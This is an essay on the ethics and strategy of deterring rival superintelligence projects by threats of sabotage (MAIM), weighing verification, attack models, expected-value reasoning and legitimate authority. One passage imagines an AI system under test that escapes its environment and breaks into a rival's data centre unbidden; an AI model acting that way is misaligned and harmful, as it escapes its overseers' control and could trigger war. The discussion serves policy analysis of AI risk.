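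A could draw the line earlier, at training any system capable of such research. But developers improve their systems' general abilities, and a system that is very good at ordinary programming will probably be good at AI research too. Developers can't reliably predict what a new system will be able to do, and they can make it more capable after training. If B's own engineers can't tell whether they have crossed the line, A's spies probably can't either.

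Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. If it were faster, they say, inspections would let states enforce an earlier line with a wider margin. That may be true, but A would need the inspections in place first.

They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have said that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested exactly where that line is. The law likewise controls behaviour with vague words such as "reasonable". Delaney adds that no one knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but that Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew its aircraft were safe.

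The lines in these examples are easier to recognize than A's. A country that brings down a power grid or flies into another's airspace knows it has done something out of the ordinary, but B's scientists could cross A's line without realizing it, by doing slightly more of what they did last month. A vague line is also likely to make cautious governments stop well short of the danger, while reckless ones, which A has most reason to fear, continue until somebody stops them.

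Hendrycks and Khoja think early, mild sabotage could itself show B that it has gone too far. This is plausible for an open cyberattack. But if A secretly corrupts a training run and B mistakes the damage for a software fault, B will fix the software and start again.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at something outsiders can monitor far more easily, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. This would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want safe development to continue.

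### What an outsider can see

In 1949, American aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive samples from the first Soviet nuclear test. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* points out that some senior officials still refused to believe that the Soviet Union had the bomb until they saw more evidence. There will probably be no comparable way to detect superintelligence, and people may disagree for some time about whether it has arrived.

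AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), which Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to Jason Ross Arnold, gives several reasons why spies might misjudge a rival's progress. They can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on better algorithms and on learning more from less data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with R1, a system it had developed for much less than leading American systems cost. Developers may also make a breakthrough faster than a rival's intelligence agencies can understand it, and the work is spread across many companies and sites.

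Spying can also make the rivalry worse. An agent who can tell A how close B is to superintelligence may also be able to steal what A needs to get there first. B will therefore try to keep A's spies out even if it has nothing dangerous to hide, and it may spread false information about its progress. In the article's example, China buys large numbers of chips for a national cloud computing service, and American officials might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. Officials could also miss a real breakthrough until it was too late.

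Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that B is crossing the line. Suppose also that A's spies would detect this 90% of the time, but would raise a false alarm in 10% of the years when B wasn't crossing it. Over a thousand years, they would raise 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, so about five alarms in six would be false. If A demands stronger evidence before attacking, it will attack fewer harmless projects but miss more of the dangerous ones.

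Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but blame the AI race rather than MAIM. They argue that frightened states would spy on each other and consider attacking even if nobody had proposed a doctrine. This is a fair answer to critics who compare MAIM with a world where states aren't afraid. But a public policy of sabotage makes false alarms more dangerous, because officials will have a plan ready and may look weak if they don't use it.

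### The verification problem

The obvious remedy is to let inspectors check where chips are and what they are being used for. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* suggests that an AI system might examine a rival's code and report only whether it complied with an agreement. B could then prove that it was keeping the agreement without giving A its secrets. The same post suggests that states could use their ability to sabotage each other's projects as leverage to get such measures.

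MIRI finds it circular to use the threat of an attack to obtain inspections. A can't justify an attack until it knows that B has crossed the line, and it can't know this without the inspections. A could avoid this problem by threatening something else that B values, but that would be closer to blackmail, and B would have good reason to resist. If B did accept inspections under such pressure, A would still have to wonder whether B was hiding something.

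The problem isn't completely circular, though, because A starts with some information. If it can see that B has built an enormous data centre, it can ask what the building is for and treat a refusal to answer as suspicious. This would work best with MIRI's kind of red line, and less well if B could cross the line with software alone.

Verification technology is also a problem. AI Frontiers objects that nobody should rely on tools that don't yet exist and might not until after the dangerous moment. Hendrycks and Khoja call the early work promising and argue that states won't hurry to adopt such measures without a strong reason, which the threat of sabotage would give them. Both could be right, since a frightened B might accept inspections that nobody yet knows how to carry out.

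Delaney thinks verification will largely decide whether a standoff lasts. Unless each side is confident that the other is complying, each will be tempted to break out first. He suggests that people who want MAIM to work should favour keeping security at AI companies below the highest level, so that rivals can see what is going on and use cyberattacks rather than missiles. This would be an odd thing to ask of B, because the same weaknesses would let A steal B's system and might let criminals steal it too.

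### Whether sabotage would stop the project

Hendrycks and Khoja think today's AI projects are easy to disrupt. The data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to bury, security at most companies is lax, and the supply of the best chips depends on a few fragile links. B could fix these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money that it would rather spend on AI.

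Critics reply that disrupting a project is easier than ending it. Developers watch a training run closely, so they can often spot interference and return to an earlier saved version. MIRI says that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Its essay also describes exercises in which players representing the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other in secret. Both sides slowed down but kept going. MIRI warns that this is a small sample, and players in a game don't face the risk of losing real cities. Even so, sabotage is a weak deterrent if both sides learn to tolerate it.

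A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how much time A could gain by physically destroying compute in the United States or China. It starts with the effective compute that a given level of AI would require. Effective compute counts better software as well as more chips, so it doubles if a new algorithm needs half as many calculations for the same result. The model then combines a forecast of chip production, data on existing chip clusters and a model of software progress to calculate when each country would reach the target. Repeating the calculation with some of the compute removed gives the delay.

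The paper groups the attacks into three scenarios. In the minimal one, A strikes either the largest data centres or the factories that make the chips. Destroying even 90% of a country's compute causes surprisingly little delay, because the country keeps adding more compute each year than it did the year before. Attacking the factories can cause a delay nearly ten times as long, but only if A acts early. By the time anyone has clear evidence of a dangerous system, most of the chips needed to finish it are already in place.

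The medium scenario combines both attacks. This doesn't make the greatest possible delay much longer, but A can wait longer before the attack loses its effect. In the maximal scenario, A also keeps destroying 90% of the new compute that comes into use each month. This works much better, since each remaining chip matters more as fewer are left, but it amounts to a continuing war.

None of the scenarios delays superintelligence by more than three years if A attacks in the last year of development. The author's rough overall range is one to five years. To cause a delay of several years, A would have to hit several dozen targets by a conservative count, some with more than one building to destroy. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues estimate that there are hundreds of targets and think neither country could hit that many without nuclear weapons. Both estimates far exceed the single site that A plans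 to disable.

In the model, B's government also gives 90% of the surviving compute to the leading company, which stops serving customers and uses all of it for research. In the medium scenario, this almost cancels the delay. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the company had 25% of the country's compute before the attack and used 63% of that for research, or about 16% of the national total. A then destroys 80% of the country's compute. If the company gets 90% of the remaining 20%, it has 18% of the original total for research, slightly more than before. A weak attack could therefore speed up the rival project.

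### What the model assumes

These results depend on several assumptions. In the model, China has about 14% of the world's AI compute today, falling to 9% by the time of the attack as other countries restrict its access to chips. The model assumes that most chips will remain in a few very large clusters. It also assumes that AI systems will speed up AI research, so that better software soon makes up for lost chips. If progress depends more on hardware than the model assumes, the attacks would cause longer delays.

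The model's most important assumption is that B's government keeps building at the planned rate, paying for the buildings itself if private investors are too frightened. But a deterrent is meant to make B change its plans. The model therefore estimates how well sabotage would work against a government that the threat had already failed to deter. A government that cared more about its economy might give up long before it ran out of chips.

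The model also measures only the effect of destroying a given share of compute and does not estimate whether A's missiles would get through. The author thinks a Chinese attack on the United States would be almost infeasible, because China would have more targets to hit and less ability to reach them. The attack would also damage China's own chip supply. The threat would then come mainly from the United States, and the table suggests what the United States, as the stronger side, would be tempted to do.

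The threat of a two-year delay might not deter B much if A is holding back and only wants everyone to slow down. B would still get its system in the end, and if B values that more than permanent restraint, even the certainty of an attack won't stop it. The threat is a stronger deterrent if A is racing too, because B could lose its lead for good.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will prevent a destabilising race for some years, until states can agree on something more stable. They don't claim that sabotage could hold back superintelligence indefinitely, but a few years might be enough to reach an agreement. The model's author doubts that years gained by bombing would be good ones, because B would move its project into protected buildings under military control and be less willing to trust A with inspections. The author thinks cyberattacks or economic pressure might still deter, but says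 nobody has measured their effect.

### Whether B would believe the threat

Even if A could do enough damage to matter, B might doubt that A would dare. Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem with the threat is that B can deter the sabotage too. They read the 2018 American nuclear policy as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

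Wildeford and Delaney also list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and say that each is either missing or doubtful in MAIM. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, visible in time to respond, and easy to trace to the attacker. The victim's weapons would survive it and would almost certainly reach their targets. Nuclear weapons don't escape their owners' control the way an AI system might, and both sides understand the arrangement.

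Hendrycks and Khoja answer that much of this list applies to retaliation, while MAIM relies on preventing B from finishing its project. A doesn't need an arsenal that can survive a first strike, and B may fear losing its project even if it can't tell who wrecked it. They think American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme are a closer comparison. They are right that MAIM doesn't have to copy every feature of nuclear deterrence, but the comparison with Iran doesn't help them much. Iran rebuilt what it lost, and unlike the nuclear power that A means to deter, it had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack.

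Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a different doubt in a passage of *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. B loses its project whether it stops or is attacked, so it may think it has nothing to lose by carrying on. This objection is strongest if A's line forbids most of what B wants to do. If stopping lets B keep its other AI work, and A stops as well, then stopping is much better for B than being attacked (3 rather than 0 in the table).

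Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threat can be useful even if B keeps racing. B would have to spend money protecting its project, which would leave less for research, and it might avoid the methods that A had called most dangerous. If B ignored every warning and protected its sites anyway, they say, other states would have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions.

I don't think protecting data centres shows that a government wants to dominate the world. It may want to, or it may be responding to another government's threat to blow them up. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends that the United States conceal, disperse and protect its AI infrastructure to discourage a first strike and keep the peace. If each side protects itself for Mazarr's reasons but judges the other by Hendrycks and Khoja's standard, both will conclude that they are facing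 an aggressor.

Mazarr also thinks the threat relies on a mistaken view of how superintelligence will arrive. He expects many small steps, with AI advancing quickly in some fields and slowly in others, so that no single moment would give one country control over the rest. He says most reports suggest that Chinese experts also see the competition as gradual. If he is right, A may never be frightened enough to attack, and B will know it. Hendrycks and Khoja think security officials are more alert than this, because they spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology even when the stakes are low.

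Both descriptions may be accurate at different times. A government could treat AI as ordinary economic competition for years, then become frightened within weeks of one alarming report. B would then find the threat hardest to believe in the early years, when it could still change course easily.

### The odds

Delaney has tried to estimate how likely MAIM is to hold back an American bid for superintelligence. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect the United States to disempower it if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its sabotage would delay American development by at least six months. If there were such a delay, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%.

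Delaney's reasons for each number are more useful than the result. China might underestimate American progress because many influential people there doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. It might decide to copy or steal the American system instead of attacking it. The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, which makes a settlement more likely, especially if China agrees to slow down too. But Americans might also think China is bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" without following through, or they might see compromise as weakness.

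Delaney's 25% figure depends on a second step in which actual attacks cause a delay of at least six months. In many of the cases he counts as successes, the United States would have ignored the threat at first and stopped only after China had done serious damage. His figures don't show whether China would be more or less likely to deter the United States with a threat alone.

The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. It would be about 51% if each were 80%, and 12.5% if each were 50%. I don't put much weight on any of these numbers, but they make it hard to be confident that the threat would work.

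Mazarr proposes a plan called Resilient Equilibrium, in which states promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve intelligence gathering, keep investing in AI and strengthen defences across society. It partly resembles Frelinger and Mueller's plan for getting through the transition. Mazarr argues that the Cold War did not become a direct war because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM relies on both sides being ready to strike first. But his plan has no obvious way to stop a reckless state whose system might escape. Better defences would help its neighbours survive many accidents, though perhaps not the worst ones.

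### Mistakes and the incident channel

Even a threat that usually worked could start a war by mistake. Mazarr quotes a warning he gave earlier with Rehman and Mueller that MAIM could become a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's projects with near paranoia. AI Frontiers draws on Schelling's argument about preventive attacks to warn of a spiral in which each side is tempted to strike first if it suspects that the other is close to superintelligence.

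AI systems that can act by themselves make this worse. Wildeford and Delaney warn that an advanced system could imitate another country's hackers, and that nobody would know whom to punish after an attack by a swarm of AI systems with no clear operator. Suppose a company in A is testing an AI system that breaks out of its test environment and into B's data centre. Nobody in A's government ordered this or knows about it. But A has publicly threatened to disable that site, so B will naturally assume that the attack has begun.

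Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters B whoever carries it out. That may be true before an attack, but afterwards B has to decide whether to retaliate and against whom, and A's earlier threat makes A the first suspect even if A is innocent.

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents. It could help prevent misunderstandings in a case like this, as the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 was meant to do for nuclear weapons. A could tell B that the intrusion was an accident, name the company and explain how it was stopping the system. B could report a fault at its own site before A mistook it for a recursion.

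But a state that had attacked on purpose would also say that it was an accident. If A had planned to sabotage B in secret, it would have a strong reason to lie over the channel, and after one such lie B would have little reason to believe the next message. A can make its denials more credible by giving up covert sabotage and admitting to any attack it does make. It could also agree with B in advance on what evidence each side would hand over after an intrusion, such as records from the computers that launched it.

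## Weighing the expected consequences

Even if A's threat would work more often than not, a consequentialist would still want to know what happens when it fails, since A might start a war.

The Prindle Institute's *The Nuclear Dice* explains that the expected value of a risk is how bad the outcome would be multiplied by how likely it is. Lackey (1985), in *Immoral Risks*, illustrates the idea with a sadistic dictator who has captured you and 99 other people. He may draw one of the 100 names from a hat and execute that person, or he may draw a number from 0 to 99 and execute all of you if it is 54. Lackey sees little difference between these from your point of view, because each gives you a 1% chance of dying.

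### The sum

By this test, the threat is better than no threat if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* > *q* × (*D* + *w* × *W*)

Here *p*₀ is the probability of catastrophe without the threat, *p*₁ is the probability with it, and *H* is the harm the catastrophe would do. *q* is the probability that A will have to carry out the threat, *D* is the direct harm of doing so, *w* is the probability that the attack will lead to war, and *W* is the harm of that war. The reduction in the probability of catastrophe times the catastrophe's harm has to exceed the probability of having to carry out the threat times the harm of doing so, including escalation.

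In an invented example, A's threat cuts the risk of the catastrophe from 10% to 6%, and the catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, so the threat prevents 4 units of expected harm. There is a 20% chance that A has to carry out the threat. The attack would do 10 units of harm directly and have a 10% chance of starting a war that does another 100, for an average of 20. The threat therefore adds 20% of 20, or 4 units of expected harm, which cancels the benefit. If the chance of war is 20%, the attack does 30 units of harm on average, and the threat adds 6 units of expected harm, more than it prevents. A's advisers could easily disagree about whether an attack on a nuclear power had a 10% or a 20% chance of starting a war.

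The 6% risk after an attack has to include the danger from B, which may rebuild, and from every other project, including A's own. Gauthier's similar test for nuclear deterrence weighs the reduced chance of being attacked against how much worse retaliating would be than acquiescing. A may do better by attacking than by acquiescing, but the fall from 10% to 6% already includes that advantage, so A can't also subtract it from the harm of attacking. The formula leaves out the harm the threat does when A never acts on it, such as fear and the money B spends on bunkers.

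### Lackey's ratio

Nobody knows the real values of these numbers, but Lackey found a way to argue about nuclear deterrence without them. In a 1982 article, "Missiles and Morals", he compared deterrence with unilateral nuclear disarmament by the United States. He thought that if deterrence failed, the most likely result was a nuclear war between two armed sides, while if disarmament went badly, it was a one-sided attack. He estimated that the two-sided war would kill at least 15 times as many people. Judged by lives, deterrence is therefore better only if nuclear war is more than 15 times as likely under disarmament, and Lackey didn't believe it was.

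For example, suppose a one-sided attack would kill 10 million people, a two-sided war would kill 150 million, and the chance of an attack after disarmament is 15%. Deterrence then leads to fewer expected deaths only if it keeps the chance of war below 1%. Someone who can't estimate either probability may still have a view about whether an attack after disarmament is more than 15 times as likely as a war under deterrence.

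Russell Hardin, a political theorist who disputed Lackey's case for disarmament, argues in *Deterrence and Moral Theory* (1986) that nuclear weapons make us more concerned with outcomes than with kinds of action, because they may bring about the most grievous outcome imaginable. Natural law theorists can reply that the number of people at risk doesn't make it permissible to aim at some of them.

A can use Lackey's method too. Suppose that losing control of AI would kill all 8 billion people alive and that a nuclear war would kill 400 million. Ignoring other harms, A could then accept up to 20 percentage points of extra risk of war for each point of reduction in the risk of losing control. But if A fears only domination, and domination is a tenth as bad as nuclear war, A would have to make domination more than 10 points less likely for each point of extra risk of war.

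McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, gives a reason to take this difference seriously. He argued that nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination, because most people would find life under Soviet rule worth living and because a nuclear war might prevent future generations from existing. He concluded that the United States should accept a greater risk of domination in return for a smaller risk of nuclear war, unless the risk of domination rose by significantly more than the risk of war fell. This counts against a threat that A makes because it fears domination. If the danger is extinction, the same concern for future generations supports the threat, provided the threat makes extinction less likely.

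It also shows that Lackey's example of the dictator is not a good guide when human extinction is possible. If the hundred captives were the last people on Earth, a 1% chance of killing them all would be much worse than killing one of them, because nobody could be born if they all died.

### How likely A is to have to act

With the first set of figures, A breaks even if it has to carry out the threat 20% of the time. If it had to do so only 5% of the time, the expected loss from carrying it out would be 1, and the threat would look well worth making. Governments therefore have a motive to tell themselves that the other side will back down.

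Lackey and another philosopher, Ray Perkins, argued about this in the case of Bertrand Russell. After the Second World War, when only the West had the atomic bomb, Russell proposed that the West threaten war unless the Soviet Union agreed to international controls on armaments. He expected the Soviet Union to give in. His proposal closely parallels A's threat, since it was meant to stop a rival from acquiring a dangerous technology.

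Lackey (1996), in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, thinks this expectation does nothing to excuse Russell. He imagines a serial killer, Jones, who has resolved to murder the next girl he meets in a pink polka dot dress. Jones thinks he has a 5% chance of meeting one, but polka dots have become a craze and the real chance is 50%. Lackey says the real chance is what matters to a utilitarian. He adds that people have a duty to find out how likely they are to have to carry out their threats, and that Russell knew very little about how Stalin would react. Lackey suspects Stalin would have believed the threat only if President Truman had publicly and irrevocably committed himself to it, so the proposal would have led to "either ineffective bluffs or murderous commitments".

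Perkins (1996), in *Response to Lackey on "Conditional Preventive War"*, answers by comparing Jones with another killer, Robinson, who thinks he has a 95% chance of meeting the girl. Robinson seems more blameworthy than Jones, so beliefs about the odds must matter to some extent. Russell stopped recommending the ultimatum in 1948, when he came to think the Soviets would probably refuse. Perkins thinks Russell's earlier optimism was reasonable because the war had devastated the Soviet Union, which was demobilising and had no bomb. Perkins compares the proposal to taking a slight risk of committing one murder to prevent an almost certain massacre.

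Perkins is right about blame, but Lackey's standard is better for choosing a policy. A can act only on its own estimates, but a mistaken estimate won't reduce the number of people who die. Perkins's reasons for expecting compliance also don't apply to B if B has a healthy economy and nuclear weapons. The massacre that Russell considered nearly certain without international controls hasn't happened in the eighty years since. This may be luck, as Perkins says, but it is a reason not to feel sure that disaster will follow unless A makes its threat.

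### Very large harms and very uncertain probabilities

Experts can be badly wrong about rare disasters. David Copp's *Introduction* (1986) to a volume on nuclear deterrence gives two examples from that year. Two months before the Chernobyl accident, *Soviet Life* quoted a Ukrainian minister as putting the chance of a reactor meltdown at one in 10,000 years. Estimates of the chance of losing an American space shuttle ranged from one in 100 flights to NASA's figure of one in 100,000. The shuttles eventually flew 135 times, and two were lost with their crews.

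An uncertainty that large would make A's calculation almost useless. Suppose a threat would reduce the risk of extinction by two-fifths but create a 2% chance of a war that killed 400 million people, an expected loss of 8 million lives. If the risk of extinction was one in 100, the threat would save 32 million lives on average and be easily worth making. If the risk was one in 100,000, it would save only 32,000 and be a terrible mistake.

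A shouldn't treat extinction as so bad that its exact probability doesn't matter. Nelson (2024) considers what happens to the argument for nuclear disarmament if we treat nuclear catastrophe as infinitely bad. With a suitable change to the goal, the argument then depends only on whether disarming, and staying disarmed, is less risky than keeping the weapons. If A reasoned like this about extinction, it would ignore every finite harm and bomb a hundred crowded sites to reduce the risk by one in a billion. It also couldn't know that the bombing had reduced the risk by so little instead of increasing it, since one frightened government elsewhere might respond by cutting its safety tests.

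Kavka takes a less extreme approach to the uncertainty. He argues that consequences should decide when enormous harms are at stake, even if nobody can calculate reliable expected values, provided some possible outcomes are vastly worse than others. For such cases he proposed a Disaster Avoidance Principle, which McMahan quotes. Under this principle, if we can rank the disasters and their probabilities but can't put reliable numbers on them, we should choose the policy that makes it least likely that any disaster will happen.

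In the first example above, the chance of catastrophe with the threat is 6% and the chance of war is 2% (20% of 10%). If the two never happen together, the total chance of disaster is 8%, compared with 10% without the threat, so Kavka's principle favours the threat. The expected values are equal, but the principle ignores the direct harm of the attack, which seems a serious fault if the attack would kill forty technicians.

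McMahan also objects that ranking the risks isn't enough. Kavka thought nuclear deterrence gave the better chance of avoiding both war and domination, because war under deterrence was less likely than domination after disarmament. But suppose deterrence carries a 3% risk of war and a 5% risk of domination, while disarmament carries a 1% risk of war and a 6% risk of domination. Kavka's comparison is correct (3% is less than 6%), yet deterrence has the greater total risk (8% against 7%). A would therefore need some of the numbers that the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

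### What the delay costs and what it buys

Some people would die because of a delay. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose a race but accept that AI that did what its developers intended could help cure diseases and make economies grow much faster. Rendall and colleagues add that it might help countries monitor arms control agreements and avoid wars caused by misjudgement. If A delays a safe system, everyone waits longer for these benefits.

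Suppose new medicines would save 5 million lives a year and A's threat delays them by two years, so 10 million more people die. A could still justify the threat if it reduced the risk of extinction by one-eighth of a percentage point, which would save, on average, 10 million of the world's 8 billion people. If A's only worry is that B will become richer and stronger than A, the delay is much harder to justify.

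The value of the delay also depends on what people do with it. Postponing a disaster by two years gives everyone two more years of life, which is worth something but far less than preventing it. Ideally, researchers would use the time to learn how to control these systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report an argument that they might learn less than we expect, because they need advanced AI both to study and to help with the research. If so, stopping all advanced work would also slow safety research. This is a reason for A to let B keep studying the systems it already has, but not to let B rush ahead, since a developer in a hurry has less time for study.

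The consequences for people who live in neither country also matter. Lackey calculated in 1985 that the five countries practising nuclear deterrence contained 33% of the world's population, yet their weapons endangered everybody. He cites the legal scholar George Fletcher, who thought it fair for people to impose risks on one another only if the risks are roughly reciprocal. Drivers meet this condition because they endanger each other and all get to drive, but a country without nuclear weapons couldn't endanger the superpowers in return.

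A country with no AI project is in the same position. A consequentialist has to count both the harm it may suffer if B loses control and the harm it may suffer if A's attack starts a war. If A fears an accident, its threat may well be good for this country on balance. If A fears being overtaken, the threat exposes the country to an extra risk of war and may not benefit it at all, because it may not mind whether A or B leads.

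### The real alternatives

So far I have compared the threat only with doing nothing, meaning that A carries on with its own research without threats or special haste. Lackey's opponents also questioned which policies he was comparing. Kavka and Hardin both criticised "Missiles and Morals" in 1983, and the title of Hardin's article, "Unilateral Versus Mutual Disarmament", includes an option missing from the two policies described above. Lackey replied to both in *Disarmament Revisited* (1983). Sterba writes that Lackey had also compared disarmament with what he called victory and détente strategies. McMahan notes that even if disarmament is better than deterrence, some third policy might be better than either, such as keeping the smallest arsenal that would deter a nuclear attack.

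The table gives invented figures for five policies in a case where A has found a safer method of sabotage, so an attack has only a 5% chance of starting a war. The threat then has an expected loss of 3, one point lower than doing nothing.

| A's policy | Expected harm from AI catastrophe | Other expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Race | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Threaten | 6 | 3 | 9 |
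| Restrain itself | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Seek an agreement | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Racing does worst here because A takes more risks with its own system and encourages B to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing isn't even in the racer's own interest, partly because a state can influence whether its rival races. They allow that racing might make sense if the rival were certain to race anyway, but they don't think it is. They also point out that someone who wants to win has a reason to slow down competitors. A's threat may therefore be part of a race, in which case A also has to count the danger from its own project.

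Unilateral restraint can mean that A slows its own research, which gives B less reason to hurry but may let B overtake it. For Patell and Guest, it means that a leading state would keep its AI but credibly commit never to use it to threaten a rival's survival. The state might make public promises that it would suffer for breaking, or take steps that made such a threat very difficult or impossible to carry out. But an aggressive state would make the same promises and break them once it was strong enough. Voters might not punish a leader for cheating a foreign rival, particularly if the country gained by it. The promise doesn't have to last forever, though, if the weaker state expects to catch up.

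Patell and Guest argue that restraint is in the leading state's own interest, because a preventive war would badly harm that state too. However, restraint does little to reduce the danger that the rival will lose control of its own AI system. A state that fears such an accident may have to slow down, help the rival with safety, or find some way to stop the rival.

The agreement in the table has an even chance of success. If the talks succeed, the expected harm is 4. If they fail, A is back to doing nothing, and the expected harm is 10. A could also negotiate and threaten at once. If the threat raised the chance of agreement to 70%, the expected harm would be 5.5 (70% of 4, plus 30% of 9), better than any policy in the table. If the threat angered B so much that the chance fell to 20%, the expected harm would be 8, worse than the 7 expected from talks without threats. So one of the most important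 things for A to find out is how the threat would affect the talks, which a comparison with doing nothing leaves out.

### If every frightened state did the same

An act consequentialist judges A's threat by the results of that particular threat. A rule consequentialist asks which rules would have the best results if states generally accepted them, and then whether those rules permit the threat.

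An act consequentialist must still count the effects of the example A sets. McMahan observed that most arguments for having a nuclear deterrent are "universal in their application", since they don't depend on anything special about one country. China built nuclear weapons out of fear of the United States and the Soviet Union, India partly out of fear of China, and Pakistan out of fear of India. Suppose A's threat does one unit more good than harm, but three other states copy it, and each of their threats does one unit more harm than good. The net result is two units of harm. A public threat is easier to copy than secret sabotage, so the precedent it sets matters more.

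For a rule consequentialist, the precedent matters even if nobody copies A. A rule that let any state threaten to disable a foreign technology that makes it feel endangered would cover many technologies, such as missile defences, spy satellites, laboratories that study viruses, and a dam on a shared river. Some of these protect people, and a missile defence can frighten a neighbour because it works. States would hide their research and guard it with soldiers, which would frighten their neighbours more. It is hard to believe the world would be safer under this rule, and Luban rejected a general permission for preventive war for much the same reason.

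A can reply that its rule is narrower: states may threaten a project only if it creates a serious risk of human extinction, which very few projects do. This rule wouldn't allow anyone to threaten a dam or a satellite, or an AI company for being too successful. It also wouldn't allow threats based on A's fear of domination, so A would have to give up half of its usual case.

Rule consequentialists have reason to want some exception like this. Kavka thought they faced a dilemma. If their rules require people to do whatever is most useful when the stakes are enormous, his paradoxes reappear. If the rules don't, they give too little weight to the consequences of a few momentous acts. Since a threat of sabotage mostly avoids the paradoxes, an exception for extinction is easier to accept here than it was for nuclear retaliation. Brad Hooker, a leading defender of rule consequentialism, includes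 a general rule about preventing disasters in his version of the theory.

But we have to judge even a narrow rule by what states would do with it, including their mistakes and their lies. A government worried about losing a market could say it was worried about extinction, and might come to believe it. Suppose states make ten threats under the rule, and each threat does 20 units of good if the danger is real and 4 units of harm if it isn't. The rule does 8 units of good overall if the danger is real twice, but 16 units of harm overall if it is real only once.

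The rule may also permit more than A would like. McMahan reports that most scientists thought a nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction, but he didn't rule it out, so a country without nuclear weapons might claim the right to threaten A's missile silos. A would answer that sabotaging a nuclear arsenal is more likely to start a war than to prevent one. That is a good answer, but B can say much the same about an attack on its data centre if B has nuclear weapons.

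## Who may make the threat, and on what conditions

A rule permitting such threats would do less damage if only a few well-supervised bodies could use it. Just war theory has a similar requirement, called legitimate authority, under which only certain people or institutions may decide to use force, however good the cause. Aquinas put it first among his conditions for a just war. He argued that a private person with a grievance can take it to his ruler's court, and that rulers are responsible for the common good.

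State A has a fair claim to the authority to make the threat, because no court can make B stop and A's government is responsible for its citizens' safety. B also knows who is responsible for the threat, and A's government can withdraw it. But John Locke warned that people are poor judges in their own cases, because self-love makes them partial. A has a stronger claim to defend its own people than to decide how much risk the rest of the world should bear.

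### Companies and private groups

Suppose an AI company in A tells a competitor in B that it will wreck the competitor's training run unless it stops. The company may understand the danger better than A's government does, but it would profit from the competitor's delay even if the danger were imaginary. Its directors answer to shareholders, and most of the people they would be putting at risk have no way to remove them. The company could instead publish its evidence, complain to regulators or ask A's government to act. If the competitor's machines fail, B will probably blame A's government, so the company would be exposing A's citizens to a risk of war that none of their representatives had accepted.

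For centuries, states licensed privateers, privately owned ships that attacked enemy trade and kept a share of what they captured. This gave captains an incentive to decide that a doubtful cargo belonged to the enemy. The main European powers gave up privateering in 1856. If A hired a company to sabotage B, the company would have the same incentive to resolve doubts in favor of attacking, and A would still have to answer for what the company did.

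A company may threaten some actions on its own authority, such as suing a competitor or refusing to sell it cloud computing, because it has a right to take them. The demand it attaches to the threat can still be objectionable, as in blackmail.

A private group that wants to stop AI may have no financial interest in the result, but it has even less claim to speak for anyone. Yudkowsky, who asked states to be willing to bomb data centres, rejects violence by private individuals. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), a response to a firebomb attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he argues that lawful force differs from banditry because people can predict and avoid it. A driver can avoid a fine by keeping to the speed limit, but an engineer can't know which of his decisions will provoke a stranger with a firebomb, or what would satisfy the stranger.

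This explains how someone can support a treaty enforced by air strikes and still condemn vigilantes. But predictable force is legitimate only if the demand behind it is legitimate too. A gangster who collects the same protection money every Friday is predictable, and shopkeepers can avoid a beating by paying him, but his demand is still illegitimate.

States can also be unpredictable. One reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, who lives in Russia, replied that some laws there are so broad that nearly everyone breaks them, which lets officials punish whomever they like. Another pointed to the English Civil War, in which Parliament defended established rules that the king was breaking. Yudkowsky seems to value the rule of law, and being a state doesn't guarantee that A follows it. If A's red line is vague, or if A attacks B after B has complied, A is behaving more like the bandit.

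### The argument from extreme necessity

Suppose a private group learns that a company is about to start a system that will kill everyone. No government will listen, and the group can disable the system without hurting anybody. It seems absurd that the group should have to let everyone die because no official has authorised it to act. Aquinas's argument against private war assumes that there is a court to hear the complaint, and here there isn't one. We also let a passer-by break down a door to put out a fire without waiting for the fire brigade. Fabre goes further and argues that just war theory should drop legitimate authority as a separate requirement, because individuals can have the right to wage war in defence of their basic rights.

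It would be hard to insist on the signature if the group really knew all this, but it has only a disputed forecast, whereas the passer-by can see the flames. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a further problem they call the unilateralist's curse. When many people could each act alone, the one who acts is likely to be the one who has most overestimated the benefits. If 20 groups each independently had a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that an attack was necessary, the chance that at least one would attack would be about 64%.

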